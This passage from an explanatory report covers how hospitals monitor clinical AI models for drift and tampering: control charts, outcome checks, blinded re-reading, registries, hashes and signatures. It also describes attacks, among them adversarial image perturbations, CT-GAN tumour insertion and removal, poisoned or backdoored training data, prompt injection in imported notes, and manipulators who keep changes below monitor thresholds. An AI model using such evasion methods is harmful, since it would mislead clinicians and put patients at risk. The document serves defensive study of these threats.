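The CUSUM gives an earlier alert without giving more false ones. The chapter compares it with a Shewhart chart, which judges each point on its own and gives an alert if the point lies more than three standard deviations from the expected value. The table below applies the chapter's figures to the ward model, with one point a month, and gives average waits for a sudden, lasting drop.

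| Lasting drop in the flag rate | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to a false alert) | 370 months | 465 months |
| 0.34 percentage points | 155 months | 38 months |
| 0.67 percentage points | 44 months | 10 months |
| 1.3 percentage points | 6.3 months | 4.0 months |
| 2.0 percentage points | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |

The Shewhart chart is slightly faster only for the largest drop, which is why people often run both charts together. The figures assume the hospital knows the normal rate exactly. An estimate from 24,000 patients could easily be off by 0.2 percentage points, which would make false alerts more or less frequent than the table shows.

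*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used CUSUM charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to look for changes in how often commercial chest X-ray software reported each finding. Adjusting for age helps because younger patients should have fewer findings. Other changes in the mix of patients could still move the charts.

### Small groups and many alarms

A stable overall rate can hide changes that cancel each other out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two customer attributes that shift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged. In a hospital, a growing number of very sick patients on one ward could offset missing flags on another.

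As with overall accuracy, an overall flag rate can also hide a change in a small group. Suppose that 40 of the ward model's 2,000 monthly patients belong to one group, and that their flag rate halves from 10% to 5%. The model now flags two of them a month instead of four, which lowers the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The hospital has to measure the group separately, and then it has to wait. If it knows the group's normal rate exactly, the number of patients it needs for *z* = 3 is

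3² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² = 324

At 40 patients a month, this takes about eight months. The assumption is optimistic. If the normal rate comes from only one year of the group's own records, or 480 patients, the formula for *z* given earlier requires about 1,000 new patients, or two years of data. A common variant, which estimates the variance from both periods combined, requires about 510, or 13 months. A CUSUM would take roughly ten months on average, and its limits would be approximate because there are so few flags each month.

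The hospital does not know in advance which group to watch, so it might watch 100 groups, divided by ward, age, sex or diagnosis. At a threshold of *z* = 3 in either direction, it should expect about three false alerts a year. If it uses the conventional 5% level to catch changes sooner, it should expect 60. Each could take someone days to investigate, and an alert caused by real manipulation would be mixed in with them.

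One solution is to divide the 5% among the 100 groups, which raises the threshold to about *z* = 3.5. The group of 40 then needs 436 patients, so the wait grows from eight months to eleven. For monitoring many inputs at once, Ba recommends a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the *m* results from the least to the most likely to arise by chance and compares the probability in position *i* with *i* × *q* / *m*. It then gives an alert for every result up to the last one whose probability is no higher than this limit. This keeps the expected share of alerts that are false to at most *q*, for example 10%, which a hospital may find more acceptable than a rule meant to prevent any false alert. Neither correction adds patients to a small group, however, so statistical monitoring may be too slow to protect patients in the smallest groups.

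### What the monitors caught in chest X-rays

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a large natural data shift on which to test drift monitors. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024, *Nature Communications*) used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A neural network was used to detect 14 findings in each image. The study compared four ways of noticing a change: monitoring the network's accuracy, the images, the network's outputs, and the images and outputs combined.

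The network's average accuracy stayed almost flat through the first wave of COVID-19, although radiologists could plainly see that the X-rays had changed. Accuracy was measured as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the network scores a patient with a finding above a patient without it, averaged over the findings. The combined monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with a delay. A flat AUROC is not a failure if the network was still reading images equally well, but a hospital watching only average accuracy would not have known that its patients had changed.

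Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images of patients from a single category. The combined monitor detected the shift when they replaced 5% of the sample with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. Younger patients were much rarer in the data, which might explain the difference, but rarity did not explain the results for other categories, and they could not account for the pattern. They regard it as a possible source of inequity, since a monitor may protect some patients better than others.

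Detection depended heavily on sample size. When the experimenters added male patients, the combined monitor needed 4,000 images and a 40% replacement to reach the conventional 5% significance level. With 500 images, it never came close. The pandemic experiment used samples of 500, which suggests that the COVID-19 shift was large compared with the changes a careful manipulator would make. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

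The choice of what to monitor also affects how many of the alerts are useful. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness, and ran them through two public networks. A monitor on each network's internal description of the images raised an alert in 97% of cases, and a monitor on the outputs did so in 52%. In six further tests, they changed the internal description in a way that mathematically could not affect the outputs. The internal monitor correctly detected the change all six times, although no prediction was different, and the output monitor never raised an alert.

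There are still reasons to monitor more than the outputs. In the same experiments, the change in the average predicted probability was the best guide to one kind of error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual findings, but the internal description was a better guide to two other measures of accuracy. Monitoring inputs also helps when manipulation is suspected, because an alert about one laboratory value gives an investigator a place to start, while a lower flag rate could come from any of the model's inputs.

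### The seven Toronto hospitals

York University's *New research finds specific learning strategies can enhance AI model effectiveness* (2025) describes a later study, by Vallijah Subasri and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, of what a hospital should do once it finds a shift. The study covered 143,049 patient encounters at seven large hospitals in the Toronto area. The team built a model to predict death in hospital from laboratory results, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data. Their monitor compared the model's training data with later data and did not require data on which patients had died. It found differences in patients' demographics, the type of hospital, where patients had come from, and important laboratory tests.

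Some of these differences were harmless. Models trained in community hospitals did worse in academic hospitals, but the reverse was not true. The distance between the two groups of patients is much the same in either direction, so its size alone could not have shown which models would do worse. A monitor that doesn't use outcomes also cannot detect concept drift if the mix of patients and scores stays the same. To detect that drift, a hospital has to compare predictions with what happened to patients.

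Subasri and colleagues then had the model update automatically on data from recent patients whenever the monitor found a shift. This improved the model over time and prevented harm from the changes that came with COVID-19. However, if someone caused the shift deliberately by altering records, an automatic update would train the model on the altered records.

Neither study included anyone trying to avoid detection. Both monitors compare distributions regardless of why they differ, so a deliberate change as large and sudden as the pandemic would probably have caused an alert too. A slow change would be less likely to cause one. Kore and colleagues compared 30-day periods separated by another 30 days, so each comparison could show only two months of a steady trend, or 0.4 percentage points for the ward model.

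An abrupt change is much easier to detect. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) describes a sepsis model that a hospital switched off after its alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic. If the ward model's flag rate doubled in a month, even the month-against-month comparison would give a *z* of more than 10.

These monitors would also miss false labels in the retraining data until a new version goes live. They could miss a backdoor even then, because a few patients out of 2,000 with the trigger would not noticeably change any average.

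### When the manipulator knows the monitor

An adversary who knows how a monitor works can keep each change below its threshold. The defender then has to ensure that an adversary who stays below the threshold can do little total damage, which depends largely on the choice of reference data.

A moving reference limits only how fast the flag rate can change without an alert, so the rate could keep falling slowly for years, as the ward example shows. A fixed reference also limits the total drop, because slow changes add up. With 24,000 reference patients and a threshold of *z* = 3, the expected flag rate cannot drop below about 7.9% without crossing the threshold. A CUSUM tightens this limit further and will eventually detect even a lasting drop of 0.34 percentage points, though this takes about three years on average.

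Rafael-Palou and colleagues also simulated an adaptive reference, a compromise between a fixed and a moving one. It starts with the original data and gradually mixes in recent predictions, but only after a check finds no drift. For sites with no earlier data, it performed better than any other option, with a sensitivity of 82%. The check keeps sudden shifts out of the reference, but a change slow enough to pass every check would still enter gradually, so the adaptive reference has the same weakness as a moving one when the manipulation is slow.

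Fixed references become outdated, and hospitals will have to replace them. After Clalit's laboratory values shifted, a monitor using the old reference could have kept giving alerts for as long as the new values lasted. *What Changed?* (2026) proposes that monitors give a separate result when the data no longer resemble the reference enough for a comparison, so that operators know to collect more data or reset the reference. Resetting is risky because any changes already in the data, including any manipulation, become part of the new reference. A hospital can reduce this risk by requiring a documented cause before each reset, keeping the old reference, and comparing new data with both references. It should also store the reference where the people who enter or process records cannot edit it.

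Using several time windows makes it harder for a change to go undetected. A hospital could compare each day with the previous month to catch sudden faults, each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier to allow for seasonal variation, and each month with a fixed reference to catch slow trends. *What Changed?* describes a more formal version for a continuous stream of data, in which detectors that start at different times share a single allowance for false alerts. Without a shared allowance, each extra window adds false alerts, as each extra patient group does.

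Hospitals can also keep some checks secret. Staff might know that the hospital monitors the overall flag rate without knowing which patient groups, inputs or dates a second team examines. A manipulator would then have to keep everything looking normal, which is harder than keeping one known number below a limit. This argument is plausible, but there seem to be no published tests of it on clinical models. Secrecy is also limited in a hospital, because the person who maintains the monitor may be the insider, and vendors' engineers can often see the settings. It would be safer to give the second set of checks to people with no access to the model or its data feed, such as an internal audit team, and to change what they examine from time to time.

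All of these defences depend on keeping data for long enough. The FAMOS platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and at one site the researchers extracted the data too late to repeat the analysis of inputs and predictions. The ward model's decline took seven months to show on the fastest chart, so a hospital with the same deletion rule would have lost most of the evidence before it began to investigate.

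## Checking predictions against what happened to patients

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can measure how accurate its model's predictions were, and so detect concept drift that monitoring inputs and outputs can miss.

### Sensitivity, predictive value and calibration

Suppose the hospital first runs the ward model for a month without showing staff the alerts. The model flags 200 of 2,000 patients. Of the 2,000, 80 deteriorate, including 60 whom the model flagged. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients that it flagged, is 60/80, or 75%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who deteriorated, is 60/200, or 30%.

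Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If the model gives 500 patients a risk of about 4%, about 20 of them should deteriorate. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps across bands of risk:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*p* − *o*|

Here *n* is the number of patients in a band, *N* is the total number, *p* is the band's average predicted risk and *o* is its observed rate.

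A single measure can miss manipulation. If someone lowered every predicted risk by a fifth, the patients would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change. But fewer patients would pass the alert threshold, and more would deteriorate than the model predicted. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found a similar pattern in data from two German hospitals. The AUROC did not change significantly between years for any of three conditions, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. These shifts did not significantly change how useful the models were for decisions.

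Small changes in risk take many outcomes to detect. In the earlier example of false heart rates, where the risk among patients recorded as normal rose from 2% to 2.7%, the hospital would need outcomes for about 3,300 such patients to detect the rise at *z* = 3, even if it knew the old rate exactly.

Sensitivity is also slow to measure, because only the patients who deteriorate count towards it. With 80 such patients a month, the hospital needs about two months to detect a fall from 75% to 65%, and more than eight months to detect a fall to 70%.

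A change in the mix of patients can also lower accuracy. To distinguish this from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, Feng and colleagues suggest control charts that compare the original model with one refitted to recent data. These charts respond only when that relation has changed.

### Waiting for the answer

The delay depends on the disease and on how the hospital defines the label. With a definition of sepsis based on cultures and antibiotics, like the one Wong and colleagues used, a hospital can label a case within days. The German hospitals instead used diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, and the study included stays of up to 90 days. These codes do not record when the sepsis began, so the researchers could not tell whether an alert came before or after it.

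A hospital has to wait a month after discharge to check a prediction of readmission within 30 days, and longer if it needs records from other hospitals. Cancer predictions usually take the longest to check. A biopsy can confirm a flagged tumour within weeks, but a missed tumour may not be found until the next scan or the first symptoms, often a year or more later. If a model reads 1,000 scans a month and the hospital waits a year to find missed cancers, the model will have read another 12,000 scans before the hospital can fully check the first month.

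Recent months will also look better than they should, because the flagged cancers already have biopsy results while many of the missed ones haven't been found yet. To avoid this, the hospital can use the same follow-up period for every month, for example by counting only cancers found within six months of each scan.

A surrogate outcome, which arrives sooner than the real one, can shorten the wait. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, Feng and colleagues suggest checking how well it predicts 5-day survival. They think such a surrogate need not meet the standards for surrogates in treatment trials, because a false alarm has much less serious consequences than an error in a trial. However, a surrogate can miss manipulation that affects only patients whose outcomes come later.

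Comparing a model's predictions with those of other models can provide an immediate signal because it doesn't require patient outcomes. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a system that compares a brain-bleed detector with five independent models and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. However, models that learned from the same poisoned data could all make the same mistake.

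### When treatment changes the outcome

Now suppose the hospital shows the ward model's alerts to staff. Over five months the model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Treatment prevents 120 of these deteriorations, which leaves 180. The observed predictive value falls from 30% to 18%, although the model has not changed. If another 100 patients deteriorate without being flagged, measured sensitivity also falls, from its true value of 75% (300/400) to 64% (180/280).

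The hospital would see the same 18% if treatment had no effect and someone had altered the inputs so that only 180 of every 1,000 flagged patients were at risk. A change in treatment can also hide a decline in predictive value. Suppose manipulation lowers the true predictive value from 30% to 25%. Staff begin to distrust the alerts, and their treatment prevents only a fifth of the deteriorations instead of two-fifths. The hospital observes 200 deteriorations per 1,000 alerts, so the predictive value appears to have risen from 18% to 20%.

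Some predictions make themselves come true. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a model's prediction of a high risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the patient then dies, the prediction will look correct in an outcome check, whether or not it was. This would happen even if someone had falsified the inputs to raise the score.

When a prediction can affect what happens to a patient, the chance of an outcome depends on both the patient's data *x* and the prediction *ŷ*. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) writes this chance as *p*(*x*, *ŷ*). To test the model itself, a hospital has to estimate what would have happened without the prediction.

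The most direct way to check predictions against outcomes is to withhold the predictions for a random subset of patients. Feng and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically, because the hospital does not have to assume anything about why doctors treat some patients and not others, but they warn that it raises ethical questions. The results are also imprecise. If the hospital hides a tenth of the alerts, it has only 100 hidden alerts after five months, and its estimate of the predictive value has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

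### Estimates that do not withhold predictions

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking only the patients who received standard care, since no extra treatment altered their outcomes. Doctors tend to give extra treatment to the patients with the highest scores, so the remaining patients have lower risks than average. The method therefore checks outcomes at each level of predicted risk, and it works under either of two assumptions.

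One assumption is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice to treat is unrelated to who would deteriorate without treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 30%, and doctors leave 200 of them untreated. If the assumption holds and the model is well calibrated, about 60 of the 200 will deteriorate. The method can also adjust for other recorded factors that influence the doctors, but not for anything they notice but don't record.

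The alternative assumption allows for such unrecorded signs, as long as their effect stays constant. If doctors leave the healthier-looking patients untreated, perhaps only 40 of the 200 deteriorate, or 20%. That figure is ten points below the true risk, but if that gap holds and the figure later falls to 15%, the true risk has also fallen by five points.

The chance of detection fell by 30% in a simulation where doctors changed how much weight they gave an unrecorded sign at the same moment as the model's accuracy changed. Feng and colleagues consider this unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model had changed. A doctor who was manipulating the model would know, but would treat only some of the patients. When doctors trusted the model so much that they treated nearly everyone above a certain score, too few high-risk patients remained untreated, and changes concentrated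 in that group took much longer to detect.

Another test of the method used records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco and a model that predicted nausea after an operation. The monitor gave an alert in late 2020, and its chart suggested that the change had begun in May. Possible causes included new prescribing habits, a different mix of patients and COVID-19 itself. The test allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and assumed that each outcome was known immediately.

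*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six options for monitoring a model that predicts readmission. After seeing the prediction, a clinician could book a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. Each option pairs one of three things to monitor with one of two ways of assigning appointments, either at random or by the clinician's choice.

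| What the hospital monitors | Assumptions if appointments are random | Assumptions if clinicians choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Every patient has some chance of either option | The same, and no unrecorded reasons for the choice |
| Predictive values in chosen patient groups | Every patient has some chance of either option | The same, and no unrecorded reasons for the choice |
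| Overconfident predictions in any group | None | No unrecorded reasons for the choice |

To estimate predictive values, the hospital gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for patients like them. If only one in ten patients of a certain kind goes without an appointment, that patient counts ten times. This weighting fails when every such patient gets an appointment, which becomes more likely as the model becomes more accurate. When clinicians decide who gets an appointment, the hospital also needs an initial period to learn their habits before it can monitor predictive values.

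The check for overconfidence does not need these weights. It flags predicted risks that are more extreme than the true rate by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a predicted risk of 10% would fail if the true rate were 15%. But the model has to be well calibrated in every group from the start, or the check may raise an alert for a fault the model already had.

In 12 simulated settings, a chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, partly because treatment had already lowered the predictive value, but it could be one of the slowest in other settings. Among the methods that adjusted for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Random appointments helped only in some settings, so Feng and colleagues considered it reasonable for this model to let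 clinicians choose and to check for overconfidence. The hospital still cannot verify from its data that clinicians had no unrecorded reasons for their choices.

### When the labels are false

All these methods assume that the recorded outcomes are true. Suppose the ward model misses 50 of 200 deteriorating patients, so its sensitivity is 75%. If someone deletes the outcome records for 30 of those 50, the measured sensitivity rises to 150/170, or 88%.

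False labels are harder to notice when the hospital uses them for both retraining and checking. If the records omit many sepsis cases in one patient group, a model retrained on them will predict less sepsis in that group, and its predictions will look accurate when checked against the same records. Holding some patients back from retraining does not solve this if the same person can also alter the labels of those patients.

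Labels can be unreliable even when nobody has tampered with them. In the German study, mislabelling changed the recorded frequency of the conditions in some years, and the researchers took this into account when choosing their training years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, which had labels based on discharge codes, but not for acute kidney injury, which had labels based on standard clinical criteria. This may be a coincidence, since kidney injury was also much more common in the data, but it is a reason to check whether a change comes from the labels before attributing it to the model.

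The check therefore needs a record of patient outcomes that is inaccessible to anyone who can alter the labels. Someone without that ability should also choose the cases and match the predictions to the outcomes, because an insider who controls either step could leave out the model's mistakes without changing any diagnoses.

### Re-reading a random sample

For scans and other records that can be reinterpreted, the hospital can ask clinicians to judge a random sample without seeing the model's output or the original report. Feng and colleagues describe a similar precaution in a project to update a delirium model. The diagnosis was partly subjective, so the people assessing patients could not see the predictions.

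*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* shows why it matters to blind readers to the software's output. At two NHS trusts, readers viewed chest X-rays alongside the software's findings and accepted or rejected those findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the software stayed stable at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 70% to 83%, as estimated by the study's statistical model. The readers may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped questioning it. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it had only four readers at each trust and no independent diagnosis. If readers become less critical, agreement can rise even as the software gets worse.

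The sample has to include enough of the scans that the model did not flag. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans a year and the model flags 1,000. Experts re-read 200 flagged scans and confirm disease in 120, which suggests 600 true cases among all the flagged scans. They also re-read 450 of the 9,000 unflagged scans and find disease in nine, which suggests 180 missed cases. The estimated sensitivity is 600/780, or 77%. Because the estimate of missed cases is based on only nine, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%, even before counting the uncertainty in the flagged sample. A yearly sample of 650 scans could reveal a large decline in sensitivity, but not a small one.

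### Pathology and death registries

A pathology department usually keeps its own records, and a government office registers deaths. An insider on the ward might therefore be able to change a discharge code but not a biopsy result or a death certificate. Someone in pathology might be able to change the biopsy result, so the hospital has to choose its source of outcome data based on which insiders it is worried about.

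Checking predictions against biopsy results can introduce verification bias, which arises when the test result affects who receives the definitive check. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and the model flags 80, all of whom have a biopsy. Of the 20 missed cancers, only five are found by other routes before the hospital calculates the model's sensitivity. The measured sensitivity is 80/85, or 94%. If manipulation then reduces the number flagged to 60, and a quarter of the missed cancers are still found, the measured sensitivity is 60/70, or 86%. The measured sensitivity has fallen by only about eight percentage points, although the true sensitivity has fallen by 20.

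Death records do not depend on who had a biopsy, but they cannot show the harm to patients who survive a late diagnosis. They also have to be matched to the predictions, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes linking predictions to later clinical events as resource-intensive.

### Comparing hospitals through Assess-AI

When a model becomes less accurate at one hospital but not at others using the same version, the cause is probably local. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for US radiologists, runs a registry called Assess-AI that allows such comparisons. When the registry launched, ACR (2024) said facilities could compare their results with national figures from sites using identical or similar products.

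*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes a registry that checks imaging models against radiology reports. Software at each site sends the registry the model's outputs, the reports and details of the scans, without patients' names. A language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry calculates how often they match the imaging model's output. If the match rate falls, staff can filter the results by scanner or software version. They can also open the original scan and report for each disagreement, because the hospital keeps the key that links cases to patients.

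Some differences between hospitals are harmless. A model that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients has a predictive value of 67% where 10% of patients have the disease, but only 27% where 2% have it. Coombs and colleagues note that the disease is often rarer at a hospital than in the data that supported a product's clearance, so a low predictive value does not by itself mean that the model has changed. Changes over time are more informative, especially if the other hospitals remain stable.

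However, the registry's labels are not fully independent of the model. They come from the radiologist's report, not from pathology, and a radiologist who has seen the model's output may repeat its mistake. An insider who can alter reports could also make them match the model. If someone poisoned the product before the vendor distributed it, every site would receive the same fault and the comparison could look normal. Two of the three authors work for the college. Their example of the registry revealing a problem after a scanner upgrade is hypothetical.

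In 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which includes guidance on monitoring, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*.

### What the Mayo Clinic built

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives an unusually detailed account of monitoring Control Tower, a model that identifies inpatients who may need palliative care at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota. The model uses 126 inputs and ran about 80,000 times a day.

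The monitoring platform took six months to build. Four people, not including the model's developer, took turns running it for a month at a time. They checked it every Monday and Thursday, usually for 5 to 10 minutes, or about 9 to 17 hours a year, not counting repairs.

The platform compared the latest two weeks of inputs and predicted risks with the training data. It also tracked missing values and the number of predictions each day. Most problems were technical, such as an unannounced server restart or a change to a database of diagnosis codes that broke a query. The team also noticed a gradual fall in troponin tests, which measure heart damage. The laboratory had adopted a new test code that the model did not recognise, so the team linked it to the old input. From the data alone, the fall could have looked like someone slowly removing results.

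The platform never measured accuracy. The team had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but this required a separate data pipeline, and other work took priority. Those data would have been an imperfect check, because the palliative care team used the model's scores and a high score could lead to the care that made the prediction look right. Over two years, the average predicted risk rose by 0.005% a day, which the team considered too small to matter. If that means percentage points, the total rise was about 3.7 points. Without outcome data, the team could not tell whether patients had become sicker or the model had become less accurate.

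Mayo's radiology department has had more success with outcomes, but only for a few models. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 imaging algorithms that the department developed itself and began to monitor intensively in spring 2024. Weekly counts showed that two had stopped receiving scans, one because someone had changed the description attached to the images. A third algorithm often failed on large images from new scanners. When it failed, specialists had to outline the blood vessels themselves, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19.

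For three of the 17 algorithms, the department keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected by hand, so it can measure how much they differ from the algorithm's originals. These corrections are part of the department's routine work, but the check is not blinded because the specialists start from the algorithm's outline. Elsewhere, a common method is to compare the algorithm's output with the radiology report. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, several radiologists described making this comparison by hand, though mostly when they first evaluated a product, and ten participants were not yet monitoring their AI.

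## Checking whether individual images and records have been altered

Statistical monitoring and outcome checks need data from many patients to detect a change. A hospital can also check individual scans and record entries for tampering, either by examining the content for signs of alteration or by checking where the file came from and whether it still matches the original.

### Small changes that flip a prediction

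An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Computer scientists first described such inputs formally in 2004, in work on how spammers got past email filters. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) brought the problem to medicine's attention. Finlayson and colleagues showed a photograph of a benign mole that a model classified correctly with more than 99% confidence. When they altered the photograph too slightly for a person to see, the model classified the mole as malignant with 100% confidence.

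The change looks like random noise, but chance would almost never produce it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a simple model gives every number the same influence on its score, and someone shifts each number up or down by the same tiny amount. If every shift pushes the score in the same direction, the total effect is 150,000 times that of a single shift, compared with typically about 390 times (the square root of 150,000) when the directions are random and most of the shifts cancel out. Real image models are more complicated, but small coordinated changes add up in them too.

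Working out such a change is easiest for someone with access to the model's internal parameters, which a vendor's engineer may have but a ward nurse does not. Finlayson and colleagues also described cruder adjustments, such as changing the angle of a photograph, choosing one synonym over another in a note, or omitting a true billing code, each of which could have an innocent explanation. They noted that experts often cannot settle whether a borderline mole is benign. If a manipulator altered only borderline cases, reviewers would have no clear right answer to check against.

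### Detectors for altered images

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) altered retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of skin lesions, changing each pixel by no more than about one step on a 256-step brightness scale. The models classified 88% to 94% of the original images correctly. The three strongest of the four methods tested, all of which used full access to the models, cut this to below 1%.

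The altered images were easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained a second program to detect them, using the models' internal descriptions of altered and unaltered images. Its AUROC was above 98% in every test. On everyday photographs, the best detectors often scored below 80% for some kinds of alteration. Ma and colleagues suggest that a clean medical image activates only a small part of a network's internal description, so a disturbance elsewhere is easy to notice.

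Some of these results are weaker than they look. The skin test used at most 107 original images, and another type of detector had an AUROC of only 65% for one kind of altered skin image. Ma and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one kind of alteration would recognise the others. It scored 100% on retinal photographs and X-rays, but its training data included other altered versions of the same images.

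Even a very good detector would flag mostly unaltered images in a hospital where altered ones are rare. Suppose it catches 98% of altered images and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If a department takes 10,000 scans a month and someone alters ten of them, the detector flags about ten altered scans and 200 unaltered ones. Staff would have to examine about 21 flagged scans to find each altered one. The monthly number of flags wouldn't reveal the manipulation either, because a rise from 200 to 210 is within ordinary variation.

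A manipulator can also design alterations to evade detectors. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) reports that images altered this way defeated the best detectors, with changes too small for people to recognise. Ma and colleagues had already warned that later alterations might be harder to tell from normal images. A detector may still catch someone who relies on existing methods, but a clean result does not prove that an image is intact. A radiologist who reads the scan without seeing the model's output gives better protection, because changes invisible to people do not affect the reading.

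### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

That protection disappears if someone changes what the image shows. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) distinguishes this kind of tampering from adversarial examples, which leave a healthy patient's scan looking healthy. It describes adversarial examples as the more likely threat, partly because such small changes are certain to look realistic.

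*CT-GAN* (2019) had already shown that changes to the content can look realistic too. Mirsky and colleagues built software that added lung cancers to three-dimensional CT scans or removed them. Three radiologists then read 70 tampered scans and 30 authentic ones. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and judged 94% of those with a removed tumour to be healthy. A lung cancer screening model misdiagnosed every tampered patient.

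The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three readers, and they reflect the software of 2019. Image generators have improved much since then, so a hospital should not count on its radiologists to notice altered images. It also cannot rely on disagreement between the radiologist and the model to reveal them, since the same false tumour misled both.

A fake tumour added to a scan is usually discovered soon, because another scan or a biopsy can show that it isn't there, but a real tumour erased from a scan may go unnoticed for much longer, like any missed cancer. Comparing the scan with the patient's earlier ones could help if a known tumour has vanished without treatment, but not if the tampered scan is the first. The surest check is to compare the scan with the scanner's original, if the hospital has kept a copy that the manipulator could not access.

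### Hidden instructions in notes and images

Language models that summarise records or draft letters are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a kind of input manipulation in which the model treats part of its input as an instruction instead of as information. Goh and colleagues warn that an imported clinical note could carry such an instruction into a hospital's documentation system. They cite an experiment by Clusmann and colleagues in which malicious instructions in text or images significantly reduced models' accuracy at detecting malignant lesions.

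A hidden instruction can be easier to investigate than altered pixels because the words may still be in the record. Software can extract all the text from a document, including text not visible on the page, and show it to a reviewer. Automatic screening is harder because a filter that looks for known phrases will miss new ones, and genuine notes contain many instructions, such as an order to stop a drug or to disregard an earlier dose. A hospital could also run the model with and without a suspect document and compare the answers. For example, a reviewer should read a referral letter about a knee if including it changes the model's reading of a skin lesion.

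Goh and colleagues propose several layers of protection. The system checks the user's identity, screens the input, and blocks any action outside the model's permitted tasks. A clinician then has to approve important changes. For example, a discharge assistant could prepare medication changes, but a clinician would have to accept them before they reached the patient's medication list. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026) likewise conclude in their research review, *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, that no single defence protects every layer of a system that acts on its own decisions.

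Human approval works best when the clinician can see what is wrong. An unexpected drug on a list is easy to question, but a summary that omits an abnormal result can look complete to a doctor who has not read the original notes. Doctors often won't have read them, because the summary is meant to save them from doing so.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Finlayson and colleagues suggested a way to detect tampering without judging the content. A hospital could store a cryptographic hash of each image at the moment of capture. The hash is a short "fingerprint" that software calculates from the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. If a single pixel changes, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. The chance that two different files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

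For a scan, the check would work like this:

1. The scanner calculates the hash as soon as it creates the image.
2. It sends the hash to a store that the people who handle images cannot edit.
3. Just before the clinical model reads the image, software calculates the hash again.
4. If the two values match, the model reads the image. If they differ, the software holds the image back and an investigator compares it with the original.

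A hash detects a change to one pixel as reliably as an added tumour, however cleverly the change was designed. But innocent changes also alter the hash, such as compressing an image, removing the patient's name or converting the file to another format. The three versions of one eye scan that Ong and colleagues exported would have had three different hashes. A hospital therefore has to record each authorised conversion and store a hash for every version, or its staff will spend time investigating false alarms.

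Someone who can replace both the file and its stored hash can defeat the check. A digital signature prevents this because creating one requires a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer shares.

An example with very small numbers shows how RSA, a widely used signature method, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of a record is 4. To sign the record, the scanner raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the hospital raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the record so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, which no longer matches. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private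 key and forge a signature, but real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which makes this impractical.

### Signatures and provenance in medical standards

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, supports digital signatures. A scanner can sign an image when it creates it, and a technician or doctor can add another signature when approving it. Each signature covers a stated list of fields, so someone can change a field outside the list without invalidating the signature. Signatures are optional, so a hospital that wants to rely on them has to check that its scanners, archive and clinical models all support them.

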